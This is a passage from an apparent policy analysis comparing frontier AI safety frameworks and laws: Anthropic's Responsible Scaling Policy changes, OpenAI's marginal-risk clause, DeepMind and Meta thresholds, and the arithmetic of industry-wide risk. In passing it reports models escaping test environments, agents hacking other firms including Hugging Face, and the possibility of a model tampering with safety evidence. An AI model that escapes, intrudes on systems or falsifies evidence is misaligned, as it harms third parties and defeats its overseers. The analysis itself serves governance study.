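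Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could use only emergency orders, which Jacobs says are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That standard is close to Anthropic's "imminent", so during that time the strongest of the three bills might do little about a danger that was large but uncertain.

Senate negotiators have also returned to a reasonable care standard. In September, they were working on a draft that combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Unlike the three bills, the draft would have overridden state AI laws.

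### Amodei's plan to limit speed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a different plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay is an early outline of legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under this plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

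A waiting period applies to safe and dangerous models alike, so nobody has to prove which kind a model is. For the same reason, it is not an adequate-safety duty. After the 90 days, the developer may continue even if it has found no evidence that the model is safe, unless another part of the law prohibits it.

Slowing down could still help with case 2, because more time between models lets researchers improve the safeguards. Under a similar power in the SAFE AI Act, federal officials could require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities. Such a limit could prevent a shortfall, whereas a power to block releases only helps once somebody has found one.

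Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and argues in the essay that the right choices can make the risk "very small", though not zero. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That promise leaves the company to decide when the risk is too high, an arrangement that federal legislation could replace.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has been received coolly outside Anthropic. Some federal law may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) suggests that the White House might resist.

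### Starting with disclosure

The practical argument for disclosure requirements is that they can become law. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both passed their legislatures, but their governors did not accept them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, observes that publishing and implementing frameworks has become close to a consensus. A better argument is that lawmakers don't know what risk limit to set or which safeguards work, and published frameworks let them compare a dozen companies' answers before deciding. Courts can also decide whether a company did what it promised far more easily than whether a model's yearly risk is above 1 in 10,000.

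Disclosure works in securities law because the investors who read the documents stand to lose money and can sell their shares. It works much less well for frontier AI. A customer may be content with a model that helps a stranger build a weapon, and the people the weapon would kill cannot opt out of the risk by reading the developer's framework. They depend on someone with power over the developer to read it for them. California's expert group on AI policy did not think transparency was enough, and also called for independent risk assessment and recommended outside audits. Neither California nor New York adopted the audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

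The other objection is that the company sets the safety level. Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. A company can rewrite a rule it finds too strict, and stricter state enforcement of published promises gives it more reason to promise little. Competition for staff and customers gives it some reason to promise more, since it benefits from looking safer than its rivals, but a disclosure law does not guarantee that this will be enough.

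The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes that federal agencies turn the best practices emerging from companies' commitments into binding standards, including minimum safety measures. Disclosure would then be the first stage of a best-practice duty, and the lagging companies in case 3 would have to catch up. But standards drawn from what companies already do cannot help when even the best company's safeguards are too weak. For that problem, ARI points to a rule in New York's bill against releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The bill still contained the rule when ARI made this argument, but no longer did four months later.

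## What developers' own frameworks promise

Because the state laws hold developers to their published frameworks, how safe a model has to be depends largely on what its developer promised.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made joint promises at a summit in Seoul, and others joined later. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would name thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below them, it would not develop or deploy that model at all.

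This is an adequate-safety duty, and it would stop the developer in case 2, whose best measures leave ten times too much risk. But the promise was voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds, which it could define by a model's capabilities or safeguards instead of by an estimate of risk. A threshold defined by safeguards turns the duty into a list of measures. If a company declares it intolerable to release a model that can help make a biological weapon and has no filter on its answers, it can keep its promise by installing even a poor filter.

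### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy eight months earlier, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe it as the first framework of its kind and count 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which paired a level of capability with the safeguards it required. Anthropic would pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level.

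Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still summarised the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This commitment applied to absolute risk, meaning the total risk from Anthropic's models, regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic's promise to pause had exceptions. The 2023 version of its policy let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version had a broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in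 principle, although many readers thought the promise to pause was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic also changed requirements when it found them hard to meet. The first version of its framework called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the number because the science of testing could not support it, and admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to resist. It explained that weapons risks came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, a risk that few employees could affect by stealing a model. That argument is reasonable, but the timing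 shows that a promise does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it just before it applies.

### The change in February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required an "affirmative case" for any model able to do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher, explaining how the company had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than the company would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

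Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and the duty to make the affirmative case. It kept a single, more distant threshold for automated research. I don't think the timing proves that Anthropic was avoiding the old requirement, since a complete rewrite takes months, but the company dropped the promise just as it might have become hard to keep.

The new policy has two columns of safeguards for each capability threshold. The first lists Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do. The second lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic uses these industry-wide safeguards to guide its research and lobbying, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

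Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place but withdrew its implied promise to stop if future safeguards were not good enough. The clearest example is stronger security. RAND, an American research organisation, has a five-level scale for how well a developer protects a model from theft. Under the old policy, Anthropic expected more dangerous models to need roughly Level 4 security, which would protect against theft by states. The new policy includes this level only among its recommendations to the industry.

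### Automated research in the two columns

The threshold for automated research shows how far the columns differ. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the newest version, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

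Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the normal pace would bring in two. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years give 9 × 9, so an 81-fold improvement in one year would count as doubling, but an 18-fold improvement would not. Anthropic compares progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

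At this threshold, the policy sets the following plans and recommendations side by side, arranged here by the danger they address.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steal or misuse a model | Complete ambitious security research; find more ways past the safeguards than outside testers do | Show that nobody, even with a leading state's backing, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
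| Insiders misuse a model | Log all critical development work and use AI to look for threats | Show that even employees with the most access, including the chief executive, get no significant help |
| The model has dangerous aims | Assess its behaviour systematically, including by examining its internal workings | Show that it has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

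Anthropic's own plan lists tasks, and an auditor could check whether the company has done them. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that in October 2026 it met its goal of finding attacks better than outside testers do. It compared an automated system with the results of its bug bounties, which pay people to find ways past the safeguards against biological weapons. This is an improvement in testing, but it doesn't show how many attacks both the system and the testers missed.

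The recommendations describe the result a developer has to achieve, which is a strong argument, much like a safety case, that a catastrophe is unlikely. The developer can use whatever safeguards the argument needs. Anthropic adds that by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the risk analysis, so the argument must allow for the possibility that a model has tampered with the evidence. Nobody has shown how to meet that standard for a highly capable model, so a developer that had to meet it before continuing might have to stop for a long time.

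In its policy, Anthropic expects to "lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks from AI" but "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". It is more confident about weaker models. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, it expects to keep meeting the industry-wide standard, though it does not guarantee this. Anthropic therefore expects its safety to be adequate at the lower threshold, but at the higher one it expects only to have better practices than its competitors.

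### Reaching the threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its existing ones. The document describing its latest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, stated that the model itself did not seem to have crossed the threshold.

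Relying on expectations makes sense because tests can show faster progress only after researchers have built a better model. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July. But outsiders can't easily check a decision based on forecasts that the company keeps secret.

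Anthropic has also rewritten this threshold four times since introducing one for AI research in October 2024. The latest change, in July 2026, clarified that the threshold is not met if AI makes research dramatically faster but other sources of progress slow enough to keep the overall pace constant. This fits Anthropic's aim of detecting runaway improvement, but a company could depend heavily on AI to do its research without reaching the threshold.

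Meeting the threshold triggers the plans in Anthropic's own column, including outside review of its risk reports, but does not by itself require a pause. On 30 November, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was costly for a company preparing to sell shares, and it counts against the suspicion that Anthropic dropped the old promise because it would never pause. Still, the public can rely less on a pause the company chooses than on one it has promised, because Anthropic can end it without first showing that the risk is acceptable.

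### Three scenarios involving competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains the commitments that depend on what competitors do.

If Anthropic is the only company that has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This is an adequate-safety duty, but it ends if Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead.

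The policy also covers cases where several companies have such models. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying as long as necessary. The standard is relative, but it applies only if the competitors are safe, so matching them should mean being safe too.

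The commitment that Anthropic calls "general upleveling" applies at any level of capability. If there is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do at least as well. It will "not necessarily delay" its models in the meantime. For example, if a competitor's monitor caught 99% of attempted misuse and Anthropic's caught 95%, Anthropic would have to try to close the gap but could release a new model while it tried. If the better monitor would cost Anthropic twice as much as it cost the competitor, the commitment would probably not apply.

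Upleveling is a best-practice duty with a limit on cost. Williams and Freund welcome it as a way to encourage competition on safety. It would help in case 3, where a better method exists but few developers use it, but not in case 2, where no competitor has a good enough safeguard to copy.

Neither commitment to delay applies if three competitors are about to have models past the threshold and only two of them can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic is then not alone in the lead, and not all its competitors are safe. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from both commitments. Anthropic left this gap deliberately, because this is the situation that led it to change its promise.

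Secrecy widens the gap, because Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence about its competitors before any of these commitments applies, and it concedes that it will often lack that information. A competitor that discloses nothing about its safeguards or its next model therefore weakens Anthropic's obligations. In the appendix, Anthropic states that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances, but this leaves the decision to the company.

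### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justifies this by arguing that the risk of a catastrophe depends on every frontier developer. If one careful company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies determine how fast development proceeds. The company that paused falls behind the frontier and can no longer do useful safety research or influence the others, so its pause could increase the risk. Anthropic wrote in February, and repeated in July, that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

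The argument works only if the careful developer, by staying, reduces its competitor's risk by more than it adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless developer creates a yearly risk of catastrophe of 10 in 1,000, and a careful one adds 1 in 1,000. If the careful developer's research and example reduce the careless developer's risk by 20%, the total is about 9 in 1,000, which is lower than the 10 in 1,000 that would remain if the careful developer stopped. If they reduce it by only 5%, the total is 10.5 in 1,000, and stopping would have been safer. At 10%, staying and stopping carry the same total risk.

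Amodei thinks the influence is strong. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy published safety methods and good researchers choose employers partly for their safety practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic over other companies because of a particular practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell those companies, and he reports that they then become much more interested in the practice. But he also accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field. If that makes the careless developer cut corners, the careful one could raise the risk its competitor poses instead of lowering it.

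Nobody has measured the net effect, and the company estimating it has a large financial interest in the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October filing for investors as a plan to use AI to build better AI, along with a claim that it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't. That makes it harder to believe that Anthropic would rather slow down and is only waiting for its competitors, although the pause in November is some evidence that it would.

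Another problem is that any developer can use the argument. If five companies each believe they are more careful than the rest, all five can conclude that they should continue, even if every one would prefer a joint pause. Anthropic recognises this, and its policy recommends that outside bodies with authority over all the relevant developers decide whose arguments for safety are adequate. The argument therefore supports regulation better than it supports a weaker promise. A promise to follow the stricter rules whenever a regulator imposes them on everyone would add little to the company's obligations, since it would have to obey anyway.

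### Criticism and defence of the change

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first. They still think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under that promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. A pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. Publishing a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment will not have the same effect.

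They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises in response without becoming more transparent. Many of those companies based their frameworks on Anthropic's, and if Anthropic says that a promise to pause is unrealistic, they have an excuse to drop theirs. Some people have also lost confidence in Anthropic's remaining promises, because a company that gave up one commitment when circumstances changed may give up others.

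Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. He grants that it was easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". His description of the text is fair, but it means that the old policy offered less protection than its summary suggested.

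Williams and Freund add to the defence that, under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason to conclude that it had not. The February announcement about Opus 4.6 shows how much room for judgement there was. Under the new policy the admission obliges the company to do much less, and nine months later Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold before any single model clearly did. I find this the best argument for the change, though the weaker obligation is also its drawback.

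Karnofsky also argues that some of the strongest security, such as RAND's level 5, is not currently possible. Competition can explain why Anthropic doesn't want to pause alone, but if a model needed protection that nobody can provide, the old promise would have required Anthropic to pause even if it had no competitors.

Williams and Freund approve of the change on balance. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which they thought unlikely, or kept the promise and then used the exception for careless competitors, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They prefer the third option, dropping the promise openly and publishing more. Anthropic must now report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including some models that it uses only internally. It must also state when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors'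 models are just as dangerous.

These reports could make a shortfall public for the first time, which is valuable whatever Anthropic then decides. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They suggest promises Anthropic could keep regardless of what its competitors did, such as setting a minimum budget for safety work or requiring the board to approve any model above a certain capability. Neither would guarantee safety, but both would be harder to abandon quietly than a goal the policy explicitly calls non-binding.

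The policy also omits cyberattacks from its four thresholds, which cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. AI agents caused this kind of harm in the summer of 2026. The policy had never treated cyberattacks as a formal category, only as a capability under assessment.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Such a company would pass a best-practice test but fail an adequate-safety one. The collective-action argument explains why it might continue, but does not make the remaining risk acceptable.

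### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both have frameworks that require the developer to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, among the twelve policies it covers.

| Framework | Test for going ahead | What the test names | Who decides |
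|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Safeguards "keep risks below acceptable levels" | A level of safety, without a number | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The benefits justify the risks | A judgement by executives | The same two people, normally |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | An internal body approves "a documented safety case" | A level of safety, as judged inside the company | The internal body |
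| OpenAI, version 2 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A level of safety, without a number | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group |

Anthropic's current test is the furthest from a risk limit. In each report, the company must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. This resembles the Hand formula applied to release decisions, and it has the same weakness, because a more valuable model can justify more danger. A court applying the formula would be independent of the developer, but here the chief executive and one other officer normally decide. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major role.

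Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is based on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, no model can go into broad use until an internal governance body approves a documented safety case for it. In an announcement about the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) said its assessments included "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

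This is closer to an adequate-safety duty than Anthropic's current test. If the best available safeguards cannot support a convincing case, the governance body should refuse to approve the model. But the company sets no numerical limit and chooses the people who judge the case. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the April 2026 update's stronger security standard and the additional capability levels the company will track. But it finds the new section on governance thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

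Google DeepMind also uses a form of the collective-action argument. It says its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them, since a thief who cannot steal one company's model may steal another's. According to ConductAtlas, some of the company's monitoring tools are still under development. A governance body that took the test seriously would have to reject a safety case that relied on a tool that did not yet work.

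OpenAI's framework distinguishes "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, from "Critical" capability, which could open new ones. A model with High capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. "Minimise" alone would suggest a best-practice duty to do everything possible to reduce the risk. "Sufficiently" adds a required level of safety, but the framework does not give that level as a probability.

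OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly on automated research. OpenAI treats fully automated AI research as a Critical capability, and its framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. On paper, OpenAI would have to stop in a situation where Anthropic would have to carry out a list of plans. But OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so its promise is conditional, much as Anthropic's was before 2026.

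All three companies have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which allows them to proceed only if they have determined that a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic covers legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents, so the Code's rule still applies to it. If a competitor acted carelessly, Anthropic could therefore be free of its Appendix A commitments to delay a model, but still be required by its promise under the Code to keep that model off the European market.

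## Judging a developer by the risk it adds to that of its competitors

Anthropic's argument for continuing depends on what its competitors would do anyway. It leads to marginal risk as a benchmark, which differs from both best practice and adequate safety. Marginal risk is the risk a developer adds to what other developers' systems already create. A developer estimates it by comparing the world with its system to the world without it.

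Judging a developer by the risk it adds often makes sense. If every bookshop sells a chemistry textbook, a library protects nobody by refusing to lend it. But a system can pass this test and still exceed an absolute limit on risk, because the danger from competitors makes the developer's own contribution look small.

### Five developers

Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers each create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 0.99⁵, or 95.10%, so the risk from the whole industry is 4.90%. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, the risk falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.94%. That developer's marginal risk is the difference, 0.96 percentage points.

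In general, if a developer's own risk is r and the others' joint risk is B, its marginal risk is

r × (1 − B).

When B is small, this is almost the same as r, so the developer in the example can't claim that its marginal risk is much lower than its absolute risk. It raises the total from about 4% to about 5%. If the limit for the whole industry is 0.1% a year, the five developers' combined risk is 49 times the limit, and each developer's risk alone is ten times the limit.

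The formula also makes a developer look safer when its competitors are more dangerous. If the others' joint risk were 50%, the same developer would add only half a percentage point, though its own systems would be no safer.

Marginal risk shrinks much further when the risks overlap. Suppose the only danger is a 1% chance each year that a terrorist group uses an AI model to build a weapon, and any of the five models would do. If one developer withdraws its model, the group uses another, and the risk is still 1%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though the risk would disappear if all five withdrew their models. This makes the marginal argument strongest for the misuse of models with similar abilities. It is weaker for loss of control, because a model that escapes from one developer usually adds to the danger from other models instead of replacing it.

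Under the Maritsa East 2 ruling in European pollution law, a plant that seeks a derogation can't excuse its contribution to a breach of air quality standards by pointing to other polluters.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a section on marginal risk. It applies if another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, such as cybersecurity, if it meets these conditions:

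- It has rigorously confirmed what the competitor did.
- It judges that the change does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to support that claim.

Critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the clause as soon as OpenAI published it in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's announcement mentioned only a competitor that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework also covers a system that a competitor has developed but not released.

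These are real constraints, particularly the duty to tell the public. But a developer can weaken its safeguards almost to the level of its worst competitor's and still be more protective. Suppose one of the five developers is careless and creates a 2% risk, while the others create 1% each, for a total of 5.9%. If one of the careful developers loosens its safeguards until its risk is 1.9%, it adds about 0.9 percentage points to the total and is still safer than the careless one. If all four do the same, the total reaches 9.2%. The condition about overall risk could prevent this, but OpenAI has not defined a meaningful increase and decides for itself whether its own actions would cause one.

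Competitors' risks can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. When its internal safety group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what safeguards other companies use. The framework doesn't specify how a high baseline should affect the assessment, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce that it considered a high baseline.

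OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. For biological and chemical weapons, it asks how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Models that competitors have released since then therefore don't affect whether OpenAI's model counts as dangerous.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a set of catastrophic scenarios. Meta's model would be unlikely to meet that condition if a competitor's model already gave the same help. The first company to build a model with a dangerous ability might therefore fail such a test, while a second company with an equally dangerous model could pass.

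Meta largely abandoned this test in April 2026. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model reaches the high risk threshold if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning that the model is a material factor in the outcome. Two equally helpful models can both be material factors, so the existence of one doesn't exempt the other. Meta kept the old phrase in one of the two routes to the critical threshold. That route applies to a model that would be the essential controlling factor in a catastrophe, if Meta can't mitigate the risk in its planned deployment.

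Meta made its test stricter but relaxed the consequences of failing it. It replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical threshold, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at the high threshold. The mitigations must first reduce the risk to what Meta calls a moderate level or lower.

Meta also still makes some comparison with competitors when it measures danger. Its uplift studies test whether people do better at a task with a new model than a control group does with existing resources, including existing AI models. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task without AI, 30% can with last year's models, and 35% can with the new one. The study would find an improvement of 5 percentage points, although AI has raised the success rate by 30 points. If every new model added 5 points, most novices would eventually succeed, but no study would have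 found a large increase. Meta avoids this problem in some of its cyberattack scenarios, where it compares the cost of an attack with what it would be without frontier AI.

### Anthropic's extra analysis and approval

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic must publish extra analysis if it both finds that the industry-wide risk from such systems is high in absolute terms and bases its decision to continue partly on a marginal argument.

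The developer must then compare its models' abilities and safeguards with those of competitors, and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to continue, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Otherwise they only receive it after the executives have approved it.

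This procedure requires a fuller explanation than OpenAI's, but it limits Anthropic's conduct less. Anthropic doesn't have to remain more protective than the competitor it cites, or find that continuing would not raise the overall risk. It also decides for itself whether the industry's risk is high and whether the marginal argument played a major role. Relying on that argument does not automatically trigger an outside review, though the trust can ask for one.

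The word "unavoidably" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier. Anthropic says that it can make its competitors safer through its example, research and advocacy. If so, some of the risk they pose is avoidable, and Anthropic should not treat all of it as fixed when it calculates how much risk its own models add.

### What happens when one developer stops

The five-developer example can show when stopping alone makes matters worse. The result depends on how the other four react.

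| Invented case | Industry's yearly risk | Multiple of the 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| All five continue at 1% | 4.90% | 49 |
| One stops, the others fall to 0.8% | 3.16% | 32 |
| One stops, the others stay at 1% | 3.94% | 39 |
| One stops, the others rise to 1.25% | 4.91% | 49 |
| One stops, the others rise to 1.5% | 5.87% | 59 |

To find the point at which stopping achieves nothing, let q be the new risk from each remaining developer. The benefit disappears when

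(1 − q)⁴ = 0.99⁵,

which gives a q of about 1.25%. Each competitor would have to become a quarter more dangerous. In a more crowded industry, a smaller change is enough. With twelve developers, the remaining eleven would only have to rise from 1% to about 1.09%, whereas with two, the other would have to double its risk.

If a developer stopped, the risk from its competitors could plausibly rise or fall. They might gain its customers and researchers and use them to move faster, and they would no longer have its safety work to copy. But they might have been racing mainly against that developer, and slow down once it was gone. A company that gave up a profitable business because of the danger might also persuade a government to act.

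Even if stopping alone makes matters worse, every developer may be in the same position. Suppose each of the five correctly believes that the risk from each of the others would rise to 1.5% if it stopped. The total risk would then be 4.90% if it continued and 5.87% if it stopped, so it continues. None of them has made a mistake, and none needs to think itself more careful than the others. Yet the industry continues at 49 times the limit, although stopping together would remove the risk entirely. The argument can therefore justify continuing rather than stopping alone, but it can't show that the resulting risk is acceptable.

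The choice also depends on a guess about how competitors would respond, which nobody can check. If the risk from each of the other four developers would rise to 1.2%, stopping reduces the total to 4.71%. If it would rise to 1.3%, stopping increases the total to 5.10%. The evidence on catastrophic AI risk is far too poor to distinguish between those figures, and the developer making the guess would lose its revenue if it stopped. Anthropic's published comparison with competitors would at least let outsiders see what it had assumed. An estimate from someone with no stake in the answer would be more reassuring.

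### Binding rules for all developers

A regulator with authority over all five could remove the dilemma. If it required each developer to reduce its yearly risk to 0.02% or stop, the industry's total would be just under 0.1%. A developer would no longer need to guess whether its competitors would take advantage of its caution, because the rule would prevent them.

The regulator would have to divide the industry's limit among the developers. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% risk and there are five developers. If the regulator allowed each of them 0.1%, the total would be about 0.5%. To stay within the limit, it would have to allow each developer only 0.02%, or 0.01% if five more companies entered the market. If it assessed each company's model in isolation, the total risk could grow with the number of companies.

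The rules would also have to apply to every developer. If four developers complied at 0.02% but a fifth, in another country, stayed at 1%, the total would be 1.08%, which is much lower than 4.90% but still almost eleven times the limit. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including the evidence they require, to avoid a race to the bottom.

Common rules solve the problem of competition but not the shortfall. In the example, each of the five developers still has to cut its risk fiftyfold, and all of them have to stop if nobody knows how.

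### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have used its adjustment clause, which requires it to publicly acknowledge any adjustment. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework that contains the clause as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI had the clearest occasion to use this standard when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, but it slowed down instead. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

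When OpenAI released Astra in September, it said the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the ordinary justification under its framework. It did not present the release as a response to a competitor's weaker safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether the baseline risk from other companies' models influenced that judgement.

A company can also fall below its own standards without invoking any exception. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, outside experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI lacked safeguards its framework required for GPT-5.6, which it had classified as High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought the model might already have been Critical. If the experts were right, the public learned of the gap from an accident, without the explanation the adjustment clause would have required.

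Anthropic seems not to have needed its marginal-risk procedure, because it has rated the absolute risks as low. In February 2026 it argued in its risk report that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

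Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report discusses both absolute and marginal risk, but a report can discuss marginal risk without relying on it to justify a release. He adds that the trust had not used its power to request an outside review and thinks it should next time. Such a review would matter because Anthropic's extra duties begin only once it concludes that the industry's risk is high. If its ratings are too optimistic, those duties will not start when they should.

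So far, competition seems to have changed Anthropic's promises more than its releases. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one, though the company was not slowing development broadly. Together with OpenAI's delays, this shows that a leading developer can hold back for a time without a rule that binds every developer. It is unclear from either case whether competitors respond by taking more risk.

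## How outside assessors score developers on practice and on safety

Developers' frameworks leave the decisive judgement about risk to the company, but outside assessors also evaluate developers. Most of them grade developers' practice, meaning what developers do or promise. METR has tried to assess whether the remaining risk is low, which is harder.

### The AI Safety Index

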